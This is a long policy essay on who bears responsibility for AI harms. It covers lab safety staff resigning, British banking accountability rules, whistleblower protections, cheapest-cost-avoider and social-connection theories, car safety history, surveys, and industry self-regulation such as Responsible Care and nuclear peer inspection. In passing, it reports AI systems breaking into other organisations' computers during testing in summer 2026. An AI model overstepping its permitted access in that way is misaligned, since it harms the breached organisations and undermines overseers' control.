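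The leading AI companies resemble the bystanders more than the drivers, because there are only a few of them and their leaders know one another. Samuel Marks, who runs a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that companies keep building dangerous systems out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. On Held's view, these pressures are a reason to organise and do not excuse carrying on. But unlike the bystanders, companies that agreed to hold back together would risk breaking antitrust law, as Benton (2026) notes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Some of their employees have started to organise anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that more than 1,300 people at the leading labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow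 automated AI development.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt warned against spreading guilt too widely. After the Second World War, many Germans who had committed no crime declared that all Germans were guilty. She wrote that this sounded noble but mainly shielded the people who had committed the crimes: "Where all are guilty, nobody is." For Arendt, guilt is always personal, though citizens can bear political responsibility for what their country does in their name without being guilty.

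By contrast, Karl Jaspers thought that anyone who stands by during a crime shares the guilt. Larry May, who follows him, argues that sharing blame widely makes people notice evils that only a whole community can stop. He could be right about how people react, but Arendt's warning applies well to AI, since saying "we are all responsible for AI" gives nobody a specific task. Held's argument largely avoids this problem because it singles out people who could have acted at a particular time.

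### Named managers in British banking

Britain faced Arendt's problem after the 2008 financial crisis. HBOS, one of the country's largest banks, had to be rescued, but the regulator penalised only one executive. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame for failures under their management by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. It assigns duties to individuals in three steps.

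1. Anyone who takes one of the top jobs, such as chief executive or head of risk, needs a regulator's approval first.
2. Each of these managers has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what they personally answer for. The regulators also list duties that a bank must give to somebody, and the bank must keep a map of who has what. A missing duty should therefore show up on paper before it causes any harm.
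3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take *reasonable steps* to prevent the breach or stop it.

The law as first passed would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016, before anyone had used it. Even so, ignorance is no longer a complete defence for a manager whose job included finding out.

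Carlos Abarca's case shows what the duty means in practice. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers' records to a new computer system in April 2018, after which many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for not making sure that the bank had good enough grounds to believe its main supplier was ready. TSB itself had already been fined £48.65 million. A firm that builds a product on another company's AI model depends on its supplier in much the same way.

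It is harder to tell whether the regime has made bankers behave better. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a good effect on individual behaviour, but they were answering their own supervisor. In roughly the first five years, the other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, carried out 34 investigations of senior managers and imposed one fine, according to figures obtained by the consultancy Bovill. The low numbers could mean that managers had become careful, or that the regulators found cases hard to prove.

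Managers may also put their effort into documenting reasonable steps rather than taking them. Firms have complained about paperwork and slow approvals, and in July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's burden. On this evidence, the regime is better at establishing who was responsible for a task than at punishing people who do it badly. Clear responsibility would still help an AI company whose warnings are scattered among its teams.

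### Safety roles at AI companies

AI companies have voluntarily created some similar roles. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, decisions to train and release models needed approval from both the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who also had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. In September 2024 OpenAI made its board's safety and security committee an independent body with the power to delay a release.

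A company that writes these duties can also change them. No regulator approves the people who hold the jobs, and the new state transparency laws in America place their duties on the company rather than on a named officer. Formal power can also have little effect in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

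David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that rules and roles are the main problem. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he blames the company's culture and its sprint from one launch to the next (summarised in The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security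 practices.

If Robinson is right, copying the British regime would help less than its supporters hope. Under that regime, managers who lack the time or staff to do their job properly do have a personal reason to object in writing. But what counts as a reasonable step depends partly on what others in the industry do. If every company releases products first and fixes them later, a manager who does the same may look reasonable.

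### Protection for people who speak up

The first person to notice a danger often ranks well below the organisation's leaders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to public safety or a breach of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

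The protection covers only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on more general laws. It also does not cover telling a journalist or posting on social media. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a dismissal protects a legitimate secret or discourages staff from raising concerns.

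Employers can also use money to discourage criticism. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) draws on *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It describes terms that let departing employees keep shares they had already earned only if they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped such terms in 2024 after a public outcry, and Anthropic promised in a policy that year not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

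Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to resign from Anthropic in September 2026. Regulators can penalise executives who try to unmask anonymous critics. In 2018 British regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticising one of his recruits. AI executives face no comparable regulatory regime.

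### Should worried staff stay or leave?

Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts, in which he wrote "Neither company is acting responsibly," reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument more exactly. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake, and he rejected the idea that private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems.

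Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, agreed with much of this and stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026) concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with what the companies mainly want from it, which is to make the next model easier to ship. He has an interest in the outcome, since he runs a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, and would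 like such people to join it or groups like it. But these groups would also give people who leave somewhere useful to go, which answers one practical objection to leaving.

Those who stay usually argue that somebody less careful would replace them. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, reports that many former colleagues feel trapped by this thought. It is no better an excuse than saying the fish would have died anyway. But it may still be true, and then it matters what job the person does. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure at least removed some effort from the race. If only the people who worry about safety leave, the companies will be left with employees who don't.

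Some evidence suggests that insiders have influence. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated, which Nolan writes was partly a response to concerns like those in the employees' letter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that many staff at both companies no longer believe their most capable internal models are safe to release, and that the internal debate now extends to whether to train new ones at all. That debate would probably be shorter if all the worried staff had left. However, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. According to Huxiu, former employees told *New York Magazine* that leaders listened carefully and promised change but did not act.

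The companies deny that they must choose between safety and progress. Nolan reports that executives at both companies argue that more powerful models also usually follow their users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they do not. Anthropic justifies racing by arguing that no rival would act as responsibly. The chief executives have also called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*, so the dispute is more about who should act first than whether the danger is real.

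Philosophers disagree about whether protesting from inside an organisation clears a person of blame. Howard McGary exempts members who openly oppose what their group does, and most writers on the subject agree. Juha Räikkä argues that someone who opposes a harmful practice but keeps supporting the system behind it may still share the blame, even if staying was the right choice overall. Jan Narveson would also ask how freely the person could leave. Well-paid researchers with other job offers can leave more easily than most people, unless their savings are tied up in company shares.

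Whether a safety researcher should stay at an AI company depends on what they can still change there. They have a good reason to stay if they can delay a release or report a danger to people with the power to stop it, but a much weaker one if nobody acts on their warnings. Benton joined METR in the belief that governments will not restrain AI companies while the public cannot see what is happening inside them. METR can do a good deal from outside, but it depends on what the companies agree to show it.

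## Rules for dividing responsibility among developers, users, governments and the public

A company can assign every safety task to a named manager and still argue that some tasks belong to its customers or the government. Suppose an AI assistant pays bills for 10,000 small firms and sometimes permanently loses money by sending it to the wrong account. One company developed the model, another built it into accounting software, and the firms use that software. At least four rules could determine who should prevent these losses.

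Under a rule of *causal contribution*, those who do more to cause a harm must do more to prevent it. Suppose an AI model makes mistakes when paying firms' bills. The accounting software that lets it pay without approval and the firms that gave it access to their accounts also contribute to the harm, and there is no agreed way to measure each contribution. A rule of *benefit* gives the duty to those who gain from the activity. Gains are easier to measure, since the developer and deployer earn fees and the firms save clerical work, but people can profit from a danger they cannot reduce, as when a pensioner's fund owns shares in the developer.

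If the duty depends on *ability to act*, it could fall on the developer, who could retrain the model, the deployer, who could add a confirmation step, and banks, which could check that names match account numbers. It could also fall on a government, which could require any of these measures. Everyone given a duty under this rule is able to carry it out, but the rule may cover too many parties, and the most competent get the most work. The fourth rule, *lowest cost of prevention*, is a way of choosing among these parties.

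### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. This may be the person who caused the accident, the victim or a third party (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998).

Suppose the misdirected payments cost the small firms $1 million a year. The developer could stop them by spending $200,000 a year on a better model. Or each of the 10,000 firms could stop its own losses by spending $150 a year on staff time to check every payment, for a total of $1.5 million. The developer's fix would save a net $800,000 a year, while the checks would cost $500,000 more than they saved. The duty should therefore go to the developer.

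If bargaining cost nothing, the parties could reach this result by themselves. Each firm loses $100 a year on average, so it would gladly pay $20 towards the fix. But 10,000 firms that have never met cannot easily negotiate a joint contract, so a court or legislature has to assign the duty. Different numbers can change the answer:

| | Yearly losses | Developer's fix | Users' checks | Cheapest option |
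|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1 million | $200,000 | 10,000 × $150 = $1.5 million | Developer's fix |
| A quicker check | $1 million | $200,000 | 10,000 × $15 = $150,000 | Users' checks |
| Fewer users | $100,000 | $200,000 | 1,000 × $150 = $150,000 | Accept the losses |

The quicker check saves each firm that does it $85 on average, so at least 9,412 of the 10,000 firms would have to do it to save more in total than the developer's fix would. With only 1,000 users, either kind of prevention costs more than the losses, and one of the other rules has to determine who bears those losses.

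The calculation also assumes that one party can prevent the whole loss alone. Suppose a $100,000 fix by the developer would prevent $700,000 of the losses, and only a $20 check by each of the 10,000 firms would prevent the other $300,000. Both precautions are worth taking. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that, in such cases, users would have no reason to check if the developer had to compensate every loss in full, whatever the users did.

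Outsiders rarely know what a fix would cost, so in 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed assigning responsibility to whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For a fault inside an AI model, this is usually the developer, which sees failures across all its customers. Many chatbots display a notice telling users to check the answers, which gives users the job of catching errors whether or not anyone has compared the costs.

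A more serious objection is that nobody may have a right to demand the cheapest precaution. Even if removing their photographs from the internet were the cheapest way for women to avoid harassment with fake images, most people would refuse to make that their duty. An objection that is only about money is easier to meet, because one party can take the precaution while others pay for it. The developer could fix the model and recover $20 from each firm in fees.

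### Young's social connection model

It is much harder to put a price on harms that come from the normal working of a whole industry. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young designed her *social connection model* for such cases. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) explains the model using clothes made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an importer, an exporter and a contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. Workers in such chains often receive less than 6% of the retail price. Factory owners can say, with some truth, that they would go out of business if they paid more.

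Young contrasts her model with the *liability model*, which identifies those at fault for a particular harm. She still applies the liability model to managers who break labour law or hire thugs to beat workers. But convicting them does not absolve the retailers and shoppers further up the chain, and when one factory closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

In the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing wrong by ordinary standards. They can meet this responsibility only by acting with others, because one shopper's boycott will not change factory conditions. Young also thinks that talking about shared responsibility works better in politics than talking about blame, because people who hear that they are to blame tend to look for excuses or accuse someone else.

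Sharing a responsibility does not mean sharing it equally. Young later named four things that help to decide what each participant should do:

- *Power* is influence over the process. A large retailer has more of it than a shopper.
- *Privilege* is the advantage a person gets from the process. Shoppers who can afford to pay more for clothes have some.
- *Interest* is what a person stands to gain from change. The workers have the greatest interest, and they know most about conditions in the factories.
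- *Collective ability* is the capacity to act through a group that already exists, such as a union or a student organisation.

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies Young's model to AI. Buddeberg sees a close parallel between sweatshops and data labelling for AI systems in East Africa and South-East Asia, where workers often have very short contracts, long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. Few users know how much their chatbot depends on this work. In Young's terms, the developers have the most power and the labellers have the greatest interest, while users are privileged but have little individual influence.

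### Does taking part create the duty?

Gunnemyr argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it.

People may have a duty to help end a harm even if they neither contributed to it nor profited from it. One argument for this uses the case of teenage girls whose parents sell them to brothels in Thailand, where they must work off their purchase price plus interest. If outsiders who have never bought sex or profited from the trade could do a lot to end it with little sacrifice, it seems obvious that they should. Similarly, campaigners against the trade in rhino horn have usually never bought any, and they do not seem mistaken in thinking they have a duty to oppose it.

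The philosopher Maeve McKeown has tried to defend the model by arguing that the global economy connects everyone in it to every injustice it contains. Gunnemyr replies by imagining a self-sufficient community of scientists who have been cut off from that economy for years and have invented something that would greatly improve conditions in clothing factories. If they could share it without great sacrifice, they too would have a duty to share it.

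Young's partial answer is that while people owe some things to all human beings, duties of justice need a closer relationship. So she and Gunnemyr disagree partly about what kind of duty the outsiders have. But Gunnemyr's examples are convincing on the practical question of who should act.

Gunnemyr argues that participation is not sufficient for responsibility. The girls in the brothels are part of the process, but many are locked up and risk serious injury if they resist. A garment worker may lose her job for joining a union, and a single parent with several badly paid jobs has no time to reform the clothing industry. Young can reply that people have discretion over how they meet their responsibilities, and that those who fail deserve criticism rather than blame. Gunnemyr answers that some people will never get the chance to meet them, and that criticising an enslaved girl is not much better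 than blaming her.

He also finds a tension within the model. Power, privilege, interest and collective ability all concern what a person can do about an injustice. If ability matters so much in deciding what participants should do, it is strange that it counts for nothing in deciding who has a duty.

Gunnemyr thinks the duty can rest on any of several grounds: causing the injustice, being at fault for it, benefiting from it, being able to reduce it without unreasonable sacrifice, or sharing a community with its victims. Most participants meet at least one of these conditions, so participation itself can seem to create the duty. The duty does not apply to people who have no reasonable opportunity to act, and more important obligations, such as feeding one's family, can outweigh it.

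Much of Young's model survives this criticism, including the ideas that a person can have a duty without being at fault and that many duties require people to organise. For AI, Gunnemyr's view mainly changes who has a duty. On his view, a security researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model should report it even if they have never used the model for anything else, while a data labeller who would be sacked for complaining has no such duty. But Gunnemyr does not rank his grounds for assigning duties, so his account gives little help when one party benefits most and another is best able to act.

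### From careless drivers to safer cars

The history of American car safety is a useful test of these rules because the country recorded road deaths while it changed how it divided responsibility. In the first half of the twentieth century, most safety campaigns targeted drivers. Carmakers and safety organisations blamed "the nut behind the wheel" and relied on driver training, traffic police and better roads.

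People still commonly assign responsibility for a crash to whoever made the last mistake before it. A 2019 article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, repeats a government figure that attributes roughly 94% of accidents to driver error. The agency that produced the figure had warned that it describes the last failure in a chain of events and does not assign fault.

By the 1960s, more doctors and engineers were asking why crashes killed people, not only why cars crashed. Drivers often died because the steering column struck them in the chest, whoever had caused the collision. Jameson Wetmore's history *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) describes the resulting dispute between "crash avoidance" (preventing collisions) and "crash-worthiness" (making them survivable). Some safety advocates wanted devices to compensate for irresponsible behaviour. They had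 a strong practical case, because the United States had about 100 million drivers but only a few large carmakers.

Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* brought the argument to a wide audience in 1965. The following year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which directed the federal government to set binding safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. From 1968, new cars had to have seat belts and steering columns that absorbed the force of a crash. Congress also continued to address drivers' behaviour through a companion law, the Highway Safety Act, which supported state programmes on driver training, traffic law and road design.

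Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2014. The new standards do not account for all of this fall, because the rate had already dropped from about 24 in the early 1920s to about 5 in 1960, when drivers still got most of the blame. After 1966, safer roads, better emergency medicine and tougher action against drink-driving also helped. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Most later researchers have found this effect to be much smaller. In 2015 government researchers estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

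Seat belts are also the best evidence against giving the whole duty to one party. Manufacturers had to fit them, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Use rose sharply after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984. Air bags partly avoided this problem because they worked without the driver doing anything. But in the 1990s they killed dozens of people, many children and many not wearing belts. Manufacturers made the bags less forceful, and safety campaigners told parents to put children in the back seat, so parents took on part of the duty again.

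On this evidence, the rules based on ability and cost worked better than blaming whoever made the last mistake. Like the car industry of the 1960s, AI has a few large producers and a huge number of users. But a car has one main purpose, while the same AI model may write advertisements for one customer and give medical advice to another. The developer can make the model safer for both, but a clinic that deploys it knows more about what can go wrong there.

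### What 272 experts thought

The most detailed survey of expert opinion on how to divide responsibility for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries on the panel, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

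The researchers divided AI risks into 24 kinds, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of party from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were and how responsible they were for addressing it. A 5 for responsibility meant "primarily responsible". The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of the experts chose the median score and at least 90% were within one point of it.

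For nearly all the risks, the median responsibility score for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Users and the affected public had the highest vulnerability scores, usually 4 or 5, but the experts gave them at most moderate responsibility. One participant wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

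Saeri and colleagues note that the same separation exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients face the danger but manufacturers and regulators are expected to prevent it. Enforceable rules in those industries give the responsible parties a reason to act. For AI, such rules are new or missing, and developers also face pressure from competitors.

The result for companies that supply computing power is less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe these companies' responsibility as "comparatively low", but elsewhere in the paper list them among the parties with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The result is unclear partly because the survey put suppliers of computing power and suppliers of data in one category. A low score is also hard to reconcile with proposals to govern AI through its hardware. If responsibility depends on ability, a company that can refuse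 to serve a dangerous customer should have considerable responsibility, though it may not be able to see what its customers are doing.

A survey like this can show what informed people believe and where they agree. It is also good evidence about practical matters, such as who has the skills to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, and more data will not resolve it. Experts on how a model works have no special authority on who ought to pay for making it safe.

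The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence but asked for a single number, so the scores do not show which rule the experts were using either. An expert might give a government a 5 because it has a duty to protect people, and give a developer a 5 because it creates the danger. The survey also did not ask what any remedy would cost or whether it would work, so the results cannot identify the cheapest cost avoider.

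The panel was not a random sample of experts. Some volunteered through a public form, 79% came from Europe or North America, and people who study AI risk may worry about it more than others do. The ratings also predate the break-ins of summer 2026.

### Whom does the public hold responsible?

After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most responsible for such incidents. Of those surveyed, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% individual researchers or engineers, 8% government and 7% the company whose systems were breached. Most of the rest said they did not know. The results do not show how people would divide responsibility between builder and deployer, because the question treated them as one company.

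Despite the low figure for government, most respondents in the same survey wanted more than self-regulation, which only 24% favoured. Stricter regulation of AI testing had the support of 61%, and 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. These answers are consistent if people hold companies responsible for what has gone wrong and expect governments to prevent it from happening again. In a CBS News poll, however, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly not make sure that AI was used appropriately.

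Opinions also depend on the kind of harm. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,000 adults ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content made with AI. Only 12% ranked the platform that carried the content as most responsible. Yet a platform may be able to stop the spread of a false video more cheaply than anyone else, even if it had no part in making it. Public opinion matters because people are unlikely to accept a division of responsibility they find unfair, but most respondents have had no reason to think about the cost of prevention.

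### Duties for ordinary users and citizens

Experts and the public both give ordinary people little of the responsibility for AI, but some philosophers would give them more. Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, argues that people in rich countries cannot avoid being complicit in AI systems, because their everyday online activity produces data that companies use to build these systems. He concludes that responsibility for AI has to be public and political, not only a matter of individual choice. Buddeberg likewise thinks people have responsibilities as users and as citizens, above all to expose injustice and to examine whether the rules for AI are good enough.

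Another reason to give the public some responsibility is democratic. If only developers and governments have duties, they can easily conclude that only they need a say. Young similarly argues that employer-run inspections of sweatshops often fail, or even harm workers, if the workers have no real part in them. People who live with an AI system's decisions may notice faults its makers missed.

One objection to such duties is that companies can use them as an excuse. For decades the campaign against careless drivers drew attention away from dangerous cars, and telling users to be careful with AI could have the same effect. Ordinary users cannot inspect a model, and Buddeberg herself admits that AI is becoming almost impossible to avoid. She also worries that the companies' power over social media lets them shape the public debate that is supposed to restrain them. She answers that people can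 have a duty to oppose injustice even when they will probably fail. That may be true, but a duty with little prospect of success should not demand much of people, and it does not give anyone else a reason to do less.

These objections are much stronger against some duties than others. It is reasonable to expect users to do easy things that nobody else can do for them, such as reporting a dangerous answer or not using AI to deceive people, but not to expect them to find faults that the developer could remove for everyone. As citizens, people can do more by supporting better rules than by giving up a chatbot. How much they should do depends on their position. A teachers' union can negotiate over how schools use AI, and a hospital can refuse to buy a system whose maker will not explain how it was tested, but a patient may not even know that the hospital uses an AI system.

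## Professional norms and industry self-regulation

A duty achieves little if neglecting it has no consequences. The mildest consequences come from *norms*, which are shared expectations about conduct that people enforce by approval, disapproval or exclusion rather than by law. Other scientists condemned the man who announced the first gene-edited babies, but only a court could send him to prison.

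"Self-regulation" covers arrangements of very different strength. A professional norm applies to people because of the work they do, whoever employs them. A company pledge is a firm's promise about its own conduct, which the firm can usually rewrite. An industry body sets rules for many firms, and the stronger ones can inspect and punish their members. How well any of these works depends largely on who could detect a breach and what consequences the violator would face.

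### Biologists pause their own research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They worried that a harmless microbe might acquire cancer genes, or that a harmful one might become resistant to antibiotics. The experiments needed only an ordinary laboratory, and many laboratories were in cities. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues published an open letter asking biologists to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most did.

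In February 1975 a group made up almost entirely of life scientists met at Asilomar in California. They proposed stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued pause on the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned their proposals into guidelines for the researchers it paid.

A biologist who broke the recombinant DNA pause would have found it hard to benefit in secret, because scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and the readers would have been the same people who had agreed to stop. Violators risked their reputations and, after 1976, possibly their grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

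In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, but some undermined the effort by refusing because they wanted credit for their work. Some journals did hold papers back, but Soviet physicists noticed their absence and took it as confirmation that fission could be used to make a weapon.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes the usual account of Asilomar as a triumph of scientific self-government. On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines for recombinant DNA research, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the work and said, "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." The city threatened a complete ban unless a new review board could agree on acceptable rules. The board met in public twice a week that autumn,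 and scientists had to explain their projects to people outside the field. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went further than the federal guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Residents of at least six other American towns worked out their own rules.

The essay concludes that voluntary pauses have rarely, if ever, been enough, especially once a technology leaves the laboratory. Its other example is the polygraph, or "lie detector". Scientists' doubts helped keep it out of most courtrooms, but employers had no reason to care what scientists thought of them. In the early 1980s, American employers outside the federal government were still giving more than a million tests a year to screen workers.

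The essay also credits the public debate with building the trust that let Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. This is harder to establish because a city with Harvard and MIT might have become one anyway. The city's growth does show that strict local rules did not drive the industry away. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than Berg's group had feared, so the case cannot show whether the pause or the inspections would have prevented a disaster.

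### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. People who did not live near a plant hardly distinguished one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

The industry responded with Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but didn't set targets for the results. For example, a company had to have a waste-reduction programme, but it chose its own target, and using less office paper could count.

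Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987, and they used the reports of 3,606 plants up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

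Members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

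One difficulty in measuring the effect of Responsible Care is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, they would have improved slowly in any case. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this effect by looking at pressures on a company's other plants. For example, if local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant does no better than similar plants whose owners did not join, the programme probably did not help it.

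Their working paper, which covers 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to output on average. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%. The paper found that the programme reduced pollution at a small subset of plants but increased it at a much larger one. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and reported a much larger increase, of 15.9% in total toxic pollution and 15.1% relative to output. The measures differ somewhat, but such a large change suggests that the size of the estimated effect depends heavily on the choice of data and method. The method also assumes that cleaner techniques do not spread much between plants with the same owner, which is an odd assumption when the programme was meant to spread them between competitors. Neither version found a reduction on average, and nor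 did King and Lenox.

The results for accidents are better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66. The programme probably prevented accidents, but it is unclear how many.

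A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and makes the news, while most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people, who may never notice. Accidents also hurt competitors. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did more harm to others after a major industry crisis, and less after Responsible Care began. Members' reputations therefore got some protection whether or not they polluted less.

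The association later tried to correct the most obvious weakness by requiring every member, from 2005, to obtain certification from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

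### Nuclear plants inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve drained cooling water from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. Other utilities saw that an accident anywhere could close all of them. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." A presidential commission had told them to police their own standards in addition to obeying stricter federal rules.

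The fullest description of how INPO works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered in 2010 whether the oil industry should copy it. Every two years a team of about 20 people inspects each nuclear site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third come from other utilities for that inspection only. They study the plant's data for two weeks and then spend two weeks on site, where they watch staff handle simulated emergencies. Afterwards they write a report. INPO pays industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

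The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a dinner, INPO names only the plants that earned a 1. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges higher-rated plants lower premiums.

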